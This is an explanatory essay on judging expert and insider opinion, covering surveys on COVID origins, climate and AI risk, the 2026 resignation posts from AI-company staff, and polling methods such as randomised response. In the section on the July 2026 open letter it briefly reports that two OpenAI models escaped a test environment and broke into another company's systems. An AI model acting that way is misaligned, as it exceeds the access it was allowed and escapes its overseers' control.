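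Experts in the survey gave the laboratory explanation an average chance of about one in five, so "debunked" poorly describes their view. The survey also doesn't support the suggestion that most experts now favour a laboratory accident. In *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins*, a group of virologists complained in 2024 that the theory of an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory "dominates media attention" without strong evidence.

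*The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024) objects to the idea of an engineered virus, but a research accident could also involve a natural virus that someone had collected. An article that treats the two as one theory will misreport what specialists reject.

Ackerman and colleagues published their results in 2024, and opinion may have changed since 2020, which limits the comparison with the early coverage. Some evidence suggests that it changed very early. Messages that congressional investigators released in 2023 show that in February 2020 some of the scientists who wrote *Proximal Origin* took a laboratory accident much more seriously in private than they did in the paper. They have said that further evidence changed their minds. A reporter who spoke to scientists off the record at the time could have described more uncertainty than the published statements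 contained.

The survey has its own selection problem. Only 15% of those invited gave usable answers, so the share of the whole group who favour a natural origin could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. If the group were evenly split, people who favour a natural origin would have to be 4.25 times as likely to respond to produce the observed result. That is a large difference, but virologists have an obvious stake in the question. They gave a natural origin an average probability of 82%, compared with 72% among epidemiologists, though the survey team did not find this difference statistically significant. Medical Brief reports that some people on social media praised the work as an important global survey and others called it a "fake study". Wain-Hobson, in *Specialist Opinion*, recommends reading the survey's detailed methods annex, which is a better way to judge its quality.

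Halstead also commissioned superforecasters to work on the question from December 2023 to February 2024. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024) reports that they exchanged more than 750 comments and put the chance of a natural origin at about three-quarters, close to the experts' average. This agreement makes it less likely that professional loyalty alone produced the experts' answers, although both groups relied on much of the same evidence.

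### Polls by newspapers and journals

A newsroom can avoid choosing whom to quote by polling a whole group. Two have done this with authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel publishes its authors' names, so the newsrooms had a ready-made list of people to poll. Nature's news team polled the people who wrote the 2021 report on the physical science, and the Guardian polled lead authors and review editors from all the panel's reports since 2018.

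| | Nature, 2021 | Guardian, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 233 | 843 |
| Replied | 92 (39%) | 380 (45%) |
| Main result | About 60% expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100 | 77% expected at least 2.5°C |
| Worst-case bounds for that share | 24% to 84% | 35% to 90% |
| Selection ratio that would hide an even split | 1.5 | 3.3 |

These response rates are high for a poll of busy scientists, and the Guardian's majority would hold even if the scientists who replied differed considerably from those who didn't. Nature's majority is less secure. Almost half of the Guardian's respondents expected at least 3°C, compared with 60% of Nature's. This difference does not show that scientists became more hopeful, because the Guardian also asked specialists in the effects of climate change and in ways to limit it.

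Future warming also depends on what governments and companies do about emissions, and an atmospheric physicist has no special training in predicting that. The polls are good evidence that people who know the science expect policy to fail, but weaker evidence that policy will fail.

The headline of the Guardian's companion article quoted one respondent's words, "Hopeless and broken". Despair may well have been common among the 380 respondents, but one quotation can't show that, because a reporter choosing from hundreds of comments will naturally pick a memorable one. The percentages are better evidence of what respondents thought than the quotations beside them.

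### Two misread surveys

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey in January 2024, journalists wrote headlines claiming, in various wordings, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American reported more carefully that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. In one case, the result was misread as meaning that "only around 5%" of researchers see a high chance of extinction.

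That version turns a probability into a share of people. If 100 researchers all gave a 5% chance, the median would be 5%, but the number who saw a high chance could be zero or 100, depending on what counts as high. In the actual survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If 10% counts as high, the correct share is about eight to ten times larger than "only around 5%".

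The second misreading changed a verb. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed or weakly agreed. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, repeated the figure in 2023, and some news stories then credited the survey to Stanford.

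In the headline of *Survey*, Improve the News reported that 36% of researchers "Fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. Its summary of the case for a pause then described a third of researchers as "warning" of one. But a researcher can find a catastrophe plausible without fearing it, or fear it without warning anyone. For example, a researcher who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably agree that such a catastrophe is plausible but give it no further thought.

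The 36% could also understate concern, because some respondents who found "all-out nuclear war" too strong said they would have agreed with a milder statement. "36% of researchers" is too broad as well, since the 327 respondents in the target group were only about 5% of the language researchers the team wanted to represent.

Reporters can also mislabel the respondents. Tech Brew reported that, in the London survey, 25% of "those working in the AI industry" would let companies train AI on any publicly available data. The label looks like a mistake, because 25% is the figure for all the researchers surveyed, most of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Overstatements can also start with researchers rather than reporters, as in the subtitle of Karanam's article on the same survey.

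### The November 2026 report on slowing or stopping AI

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The headline and summary do not identify the pollster, the sample or the wording of the question, and a search in early December did not find the survey. Without these details, readers cannot check the result as they can with the London or AI Impacts surveys.

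Even if the figure is accurate, it combines two very different policies. Suppose 38% of respondents want slower development, 14% want it to stop, and 48% want neither. Then 52% favour "slowing or stopping", but shortening this to "half of AI researchers want to stop AI" overstates support for a halt almost fourfold. The distinction matters to the public too. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a more cautious position, asking for tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible.

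Uneven response rates can also easily produce a narrow majority. If 53% of respondents favour slowing or stopping, the field would be evenly split if those in favour were just 1.13 times as likely to reply as everyone else. In the AI Impacts survey, traits such as working in industry were associated with response rates that differed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The closest earlier figure comes from the London survey of 2024. Tech Brew reported that about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that opposition has grown from 40% to more than half, because the questions were different. Someone can reject the fastest possible development and still be content with the current speed. Opposition may well have grown after two years of rapid progress. The November report is a reason to look for better evidence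 of this, but without the survey itself, its figure is too poorly supported to cite as an estimate for the field.

### Questions to ask about an article

A reader who needs to rely on an article can email the reporter, who may be willing to explain how they found their sources. These questions are worth answering first:

- How many specialists did the reporter contact, how many replied, and how many of those appear in the article?
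- Would these people have been in the article if they had held the opposite view?
- What are they experts in? Brandt and Segal asked 350 foreign policy specialists how countries would govern AI by 2035, which suits their training much better than a question about whether AI systems will escape human control.
- If the article quotes two sides, does it give any evidence of how many specialists are on each?
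- Is each number a probability or a share of people?
- Which words did respondents actually agree to, and has "plausible" become "likely", "fear" or "warn"?
- Does a combined figure, such as "slow or stop", hide a much smaller number for the more dramatic option?
- When did the specialists give their answers, and what has happened since?
- Can someone find the original survey, with its questions and response rate?

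## Judging what insiders say their colleagues believe

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an AI model. In one post he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

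Coxon was describing other people's beliefs as well as his own. Insiders often make such claims about closed groups, and outsiders rarely have better evidence.

### Who said what in September 2026

Staff at several AI companies replied within a day or two. Zeteo collected many of their posts, and Nolan (2026) reported others in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, had posted his own doubts hours before Coxon resigned, and they appear in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

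| Person | Position | Own view | Claim about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | "A strong chance" of humanity's end unless AI development slows soon | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | Over 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | "We" believe AI could kill everyone |
| Samuel Marks | Head of a safety team, Anthropic | No reliable way to align AI yet | More senior staff are more concerned |
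| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic | No workable plan yet for self-improving AI | "A common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Scared; would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival | "A great many" colleagues would do the same |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Agrees with Coxon | "Many researchers" think they may be building something that could kill everyone |
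| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Does not know his probability of extinction; finds the pace terrifying | None |
| Aidan Clark | Vice-president of research, OpenAI | Unsure whether things are moving too fast | None |

Only Hubinger gave a probability, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that it was a personal estimate. Nobody estimated what share of their colleagues agreed. "Could kill us all" is also a weak claim, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can sincerely make it.

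Reporters changed how many people Coxon's claim covered. He wrote about "the people building AI", but MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the belief to "some" of them. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher", and adds that he understood the risks as "most of his peers" did. Coxon himself said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but felt locked in a race.

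The deadlines also differed, since Coxon wrote about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years. If the danger were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The summary of paddo's post changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes his claim more than twice as strong. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but that survey question had no deadline and also counted severe disempowerment.

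Some very senior people partly agreed with Coxon, in statements that did not estimate the chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he did not want to halt the training of new models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to want what people want it to want.) Chivers reported that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

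The critics were mostly outsiders. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly dismissed the warnings too, though paddo could find no first-hand source for one quotation attributed to him. Security researcher Artem Dinaburg told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, but he declined to predict the future.

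These critics disputed the danger more than they disputed what staff believed. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that the thinking Coxon describes is probably common, though not universal, at the two companies. But he doubts that people there know enough outside their technical field to judge whether AI could wipe out humanity. The two questions are separate, so a reader could instead believe that the staff are right about the danger and that Coxon exaggerated how many of them see it.

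### The staff who said nothing

Several thousand people work at these companies, and nearly all of them posted nothing. Suppose 5,000 could have replied and 20 publicly agreed with Coxon. If 80% shared his fear, one in 200 of the worried employees spoke up, and if 10% shared it, one in 25 of them spoke up. Either rate is believable for a public statement about one's own employer, so we can't infer from the number of posts whether the true share is closer to 10% or 80%.

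The lack of public contradiction from colleagues is also weak evidence. An employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain by saying so to millions of excited readers, and the press would have been less likely to cover such a post.

The posts are more informative as reports about colleagues, because each writer has heard many people talk, but their value depends on which people. Accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, while Marcus puts his time at OpenAI at more than two years. He was so better placed to describe OpenAI, the company where he found less concern. As paddo argues, the support from current Anthropic staff matters more than how long Coxon was there. But Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", all work on safety, so their closest colleagues probably also chose to work on AI's dangers.

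### Friends who think alike

Friends tend to have similar opinions, partly because people choose friends like themselves and partly because friends influence each other. An honest insider can therefore give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 30 of them worried about extinction, and everyone has ten close colleagues. If six of each worried employee's close colleagues are worried and four aren't, there are 30 × 4 = 120 ties between worried and unworried staff, so the 70 unworried employees have on average about 1.7 worried close colleagues each. A worried employee will say that 60% of the people around them are worried and an unworried one will say 17%, while the true share across the company is 30%.

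If only worried employees post on X, the public hears 60% from all of them. Twenty such posts are weaker confirmation than they seem, because they all have the same bias.

People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that about 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only about 33% would. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that this can be reasonable, because someone who knows only their own opinion should estimate that two-thirds of people share it. The mistake is to keep giving one's own opinion extra weight after learning what others think, which Krueger and Clement (1994) found that people do.

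An outsider can't remove these biases but can ask the insider about them. How many colleagues do they have in mind, and in which teams? Did those colleagues state a view, or did the insider infer it from their mood? Can the insider name anyone who disagrees? "A common sentiment amongst my peers" is much stronger evidence if it comes from 40 conversations across a company than if it comes from lunches with one safety team.

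### Asking everyone about their social circle

The same knowledge of friends and colleagues becomes useful when a pollster collects it from a broad sample. Before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues added a question to national polls that asked people what percentage of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. The answers predicted the results better than people's own voting intentions did, and helped explain why some voters changed their minds at the last minute (*Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, 2018). Some of the same researchers later found that the method also helps in elections with many parties.

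There are several likely reasons. Each respondent supplies information about people the pollster never reached, and may be more willing to reveal a friend's embarrassing choice than their own. Friends also influence how a person eventually votes. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) found that people's mistakes about the general population come largely from generalising from their own circle, which suggests that they know that circle fairly well.

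The imaginary company shows how the method reduces non-response bias. If all 100 employees report on their ten close colleagues, the average is exactly 30%, because the high reports from worried staff and the low ones from unworried staff balance out. Now let worried employees be twice as likely to answer. A direct question about their own views gives

(2 × 30) / (2 × 30 + 70) = 46%.

The average of their reports about colleagues is

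(60 × 60% + 70 × 17.1%) / 130 = 37%.

That is still too high, but the question about colleagues has removed more than half of the error.

A question for AI staff might be: "Think of the ten colleagues you worked with most in the past month. How many of them do you think would put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 at 10% or more? How many are you unsure about?" Asking instead about the ten colleagues they discuss AI risk with most often would be a mistake, because it would favour people who bring the subject up.

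Nobody has yet shown that asking people what their peers think works as well for beliefs about catastrophic risks as it does for predicting votes. Pollsters can check an election forecast within days, and friends often tell each other how they will vote. Colleagues may never have told each other what percentage chance they give to extinction, and some may hide what they think.

### When people hide what they think

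In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when social pressure leads people to state a public view that differs from their private one. It can make an opinion seem rare for years and then suddenly seem universal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already explained the mechanism with a simple model. In a version with ten employees who share the same fear, the first will speak regardless of the others, the second will speak once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second employee instead waits for two people, only the first ever speaks, even though all ten are as afraid as before.

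The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the September replies a "preference cascade", a term for this kind of chain reaction. Earlier resignations fit the idea. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. According to paddo, colleagues mostly stayed silent both times. They may have agreed even then, so the burst of agreement in September does not prove that anyone had changed their mind. But the summer's security incidents may have changed many minds, and people who do not really share a view can join a cascade because they feel awkward about being the exception.

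All this hiding can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found it in American opinion on climate policy. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major policies, but on average people guessed that only 37–43% did. In an AI company, every member of a team could be frightened and conclude from the others' calm faces that nobody else was.

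Staff have good reasons to understate a fear of AI. They may worry about their jobs, confidentiality rules, or looking like cranks. Anyone who admits to believing there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone also has to explain to their family why they still work on it. Staff may also own shares, and according to Nolan, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

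Insiders also have reasons to overstate their concern. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. A safety researcher's budget may also depend on the danger looking serious. In a company that presents itself as the careful one, worry can be a sign of belonging, and an unworried newcomer may learn to sound concerned. Preference falsification could therefore make staff seem less afraid than they are at some companies and more afraid than they are at others.

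What people give up helps show whether they are sincere. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his shares to leave, and Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Someone who wanted to raise Anthropic's share price would hardly have done this, so it is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, though not of how many colleagues agree. Thomas's offer to burn his shares is weaker evidence because he gave up nothing by making it.

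Outsiders can compare a company's public statements with its lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology firms have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. His claim is a reason to be cautious about executives' statements, but a company's lobbying is a poor guide to what its engineers privately believe.

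If Marks is right that senior staff are more concerned, statements by prominent people will overstate the average employee's fear even if they are all honest. Senior people may know more about unreleased models. They may also have more freedom to say what they think, in which case Marks has heard the fears of senior colleagues and missed those of junior ones.

### The July 2026 open letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, many insiders had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In the version with 1,171 signatures, the signatories warn that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They ask the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, but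 do not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

People could sign such a cautious request for different reasons. In the published comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, the world should introduce it with care. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In other words, he wanted people who privately saw this need to know that others saw it too, the usual remedy for pluralistic ignorance.

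To turn 1,171 signatures into a share, a reader needs to know how many people could have signed. The share is 23% if that number was 5,000 and 6% if it was 20,000. Neither total is obviously wrong, because "employees of frontier AI companies" could mean the researchers who train the largest models or everyone on the payroll, including Google's and Meta's huge workforces. The number of signatures also grew after publication. Nolan counted more than 1,200 the next day and more than 1,300 by September. The increase could reflect growing concern or just more time to hear about the letter.

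Even a correct share would not measure private belief. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, so an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing and may have felt some pressure to. A signature is stronger evidence of belief when the signer's employer opposes the letter. Organisers could make future letters much more useful by reporting how many people they contacted at each company and how many signed. They could also let people who didn't sign record anonymously that they had read the text and disagreed.

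### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

An employer that surveys its staff can count how many people it asks. For *The AI expectations gap*, a survey published by Anthropic, 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly identical questions in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but expected very different things by 2030.

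| By 2030 | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work | Over half | 5% (those with jobs) |

Sacher and colleagues found that staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so they seem to reason similarly about jobs but start from different expectations of the technology.

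The key findings don't cover catastrophic risk, and respondents' views on it can't be inferred from the figures for Nobel-level discoveries, because someone who expects such discoveries by 2030 might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 50%. With 1,334 respondents, the sampling error on a yes-or-no question would be under three percentage points. If staff trusted their employer enough to answer honestly, one published question about extinction could have revealed more about opinion at Anthropic than all the September posts together.

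### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows why such trust may be hard to get. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had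 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. But an OpenAI employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute that involved contact with outsiders may decide not to answer a pollster, even if OpenAI's version is entirely true. If 500 of 1,000 employees were worried, and the share of them willing to speak fell from 10% to 2%, the number of public warnings would drop from 50 to 10 without any change in opinion. Silence from OpenAI staff after October is therefore weaker evidence that they are not worried than silence before it. The dismissals do not show how large this effect was, and the September posts by Wolfe and Clark show that some staff had felt able to express doubts under their own names.

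### Randomised response

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, is a way to protect people even from the pollster. A simple later version needs only a coin. Each employee tosses one before answering a question such as "Do you think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036?" Those who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and the rest answer truthfully. Nobody else sees the coin, so the pollster can't tell whether someone who said yes meant it or just got heads.

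The pollster can still work out the total. If t is the share whose true answer is yes, the expected share of yes answers is

0.5 + 0.5t.

When 62% of respondents say yes, t = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 24%.

The protection costs a lot of precision, because the coin supplies half of the answers and the pollster has to double any random error. With n respondents and a share y of yes answers, the 95% margin is

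1.96 × 2 × √(y(1 − y)/n).

With 100 people and a result of 62%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 43%. A direct question to 100 people would have a margin of about 8 points if everyone answered honestly. The coin method needs about 520 people to match that, so it suits a whole company much better than a team of 30.

It also protects only people who answer yes. If 24% of staff would truthfully say yes, an employer who sees someone's yes can raise its estimate of the chance that they are worried only from 24% to 39% (0.24/0.62). But a no always comes from someone who got tails and isn't worried. The pollster should therefore word the question so that yes is the risky answer. At a company where it is embarrassing not to worry, the question should ask whether the chance of extinction is below 10%.

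Some people will not follow the instructions. An employee who gets heads may refuse to say yes to something they consider absurd or dangerous to admit. If one in ten of the employees who get heads says no, the share of yes answers falls from 62% to 57%, and the estimate drops from 24% to 14%. Researchers should test the instructions before the survey, as they would any other question.

Randomised response has passed at least one good test against a known result. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion, then compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure, which was the sensitive answer, and randomised response came much closer. However, the voters were reporting something they had done. An engineer who has never settled on a probability has no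 hidden answer for the method to draw out.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A second-order question asks people what they think others will say. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use such questions to look for knowledge that the majority lacks. They ask people to answer a question and to predict how everyone else will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

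One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so because it is the state's best-known city. Suppose that 60% say yes and predict that only 20% will say no. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but also know that many people will get it wrong, so they predict that 45% will say no. The average prediction for no is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30%.

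In fact 40% say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular. It is also correct, although it lost the vote. Across several sets of questions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

The rule depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. If the people who know about Harrisburg assumed that nearly everyone else did too, they might predict that 90% would say no. The average prediction would then rise to 48%, above the actual 40%, and the rule would choose the wrong answer. The false consensus effect can cause this error. Small samples can also mislead, because with 50 respondents the margin of error on a 40% result is about 14 points, so the gap between that result and a prediction of 30% may be due to chance.

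For AI catastrophe, the larger difficulty is that there may be no informed minority. Suppose 40% of an AI company's staff say no when asked whether AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, but staff predicted, on average, that only 30% would. "No" is again the surprisingly popular answer. Those 40% may understand something their colleagues have missed, or unworried staff may keep quiet because worry is the expected attitude, which leads their colleagues to underestimate how many of them there are. The second explanation could produce the same numbers even if the worried staff are right.

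The two questions are still worth asking together, because the gap between the answers measures how well insiders know their colleagues. In this example, staff expected 70% of their colleagues to be worried, and the true figure was 60%. If an employee of that company tells an outsider that "almost everyone here is scared", the outsider can use that gap as a reason to discount the claim a little.

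## Checking expert judgement against what happened

Even a perfect survey of specialists shows only what they believe. To find out whether those beliefs deserve trust, someone has to compare the specialists' forecasts with events. This is easy for weather forecasts, which can be checked every day. A specialist who gives a 30% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years gets one result per decade. That result is usually no attack, which people who thought the risk was tiny also expected.

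### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 completed it. He asked how likely an attack involving a nuclear explosion was to occur somewhere in the world within ten years. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the 79 people who answered this question gave an average of 29.2% and a median of 20%, and that four of them said 100%.

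No attack came. This proves the four people who said 100% wrong, but it says much less about everyone else. To measure how much, we can compare the experts with a rival who made a different forecast, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability the experts gave to what happened) / (probability the rival gave to what happened).

If the rival had put the chance of an attack at 1%, the rival would have given a quiet decade a 99% chance, compared with the experts' 71%. The quiet decade therefore multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by 0.71/0.99, or about 0.72. A reader who began by thinking each side equally likely to be right should now give the experts a 42% chance of being right and the rival 58%. About nine such decades would bring the odds to 20 to 1 against the experts, whereas a single attack would have multiplied the odds in their favour by 29. Forecasts of smaller risks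 are even harder to tell apart. If one person says 1% a decade and another says 0.1%, a quiet decade changes the odds between them by less than 1%.

People often read too much into an event not happening. The experts' five-year estimates averaged 16% for a nuclear attack, 20% each for major biological and chemical attacks by terrorists, and 27% for a large radioactive "dirty bomb" attack. If the four risks were independent, these estimates implied a 39% chance that none of the attacks would happen in the five years. Yet four years after the survey, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the estimates to be valid.

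Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also judge the experts' predictions poor. They calculate the chance of four five-year periods in a row without an attack if a forecaster's estimate was right. It is 4% for someone who gave a 55% chance of an attack in each period, but 52% for someone who gave 15%, which is close to the nuclear average. Twenty years without an attack are therefore little evidence against a forecast of 15%. The experts were also forecasting only the first of the four periods. In another calculation, offered purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues start from the full spread of answers and add one decade without an attack. The average chance of a nuclear attack in ten years falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

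Even the absence of a nuclear attack since 1945 does not quite prove that the experts' estimate was too high. A risk of 29.2% a decade is about 3.4% a year, which would give a 6% chance of no attack in 81 years. The experts could also object that most of them were thinking of terrorists, who were a much smaller nuclear threat for most of that time.

The wording of the questions also affects the score. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States and others blamed the Syrian government, but Lugar's question covered only chemical attacks by terrorists. An expert who expected a major chemical attack of some kind therefore gets no credit, even though one happened.

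Other features of the survey give better reasons for caution than the quiet decade does. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, although a steady risk of 15% over five years implies about 28% over ten. Lugar's team chose people it knew, and Lugar phoned some of them himself. He had co-written the law behind a large programme to secure Soviet weapons. He wrote plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that 105 of the 119 later documents citing the survey use or repeat it without serious criticism.

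### Forecasts of nuclear terrorism

Lugar's list of respondents includes Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defence. The survey kept individual answers private, but Allison made public forecasts. In 1995 he warned that, without a determined programme of action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade. In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next ten years was more likely than not "on the current path". In December 2008 a congressional commission that included him predicted that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013.

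None of the predicted events happened. If "more likely than not" means 51%, the decade without one after the 2004 book halves the odds favouring Allison over a rival who said 1%. The commission's forecast covers some of the same years, so it is not a fully separate miss.

Allison's forecasts are also hard to score because each assumed that the world would stay on its current path. Governments held a series of summits on securing nuclear material from 2010 to 2016, so Allison can reasonably argue that the world changed course, but a critic can answer that the same argument could excuse any failed warning. Neither can prove the point now, because Allison did not give a second probability for a world that took precautions. A forecast such as "50% if spending stays the same and 10% if it doubles" is much easier to check.

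Higher probability estimates are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. The blog's founder, Jeffrey Lewis, would have put the risk about ten times lower. If each estimate held every year, the 19 quiet years that followed had a 1.4% chance under Garwin's 20% and a 68% chance under Lewis's 2%, which favours Lewis by about 47 to 1. With Garwin's lower figure of 10%, the ratio is only about 5 to 1. But Garwin's forecast covered a single year, and that year alone is very weak evidence against him.

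### Tetlock's studies of political experts

Researchers can learn more about expert judgement from questions that often get clear answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts were on average roughly as accurate as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-read outsiders. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who combined several.

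Tetlock found that about 15% of the outcomes experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. A confident expert's claim that a catastrophe is impossible is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. But the 15% figure can't be taken as the chance of a catastrophe that an expert dismisses, because Tetlock chose questions whose answers were in doubt.

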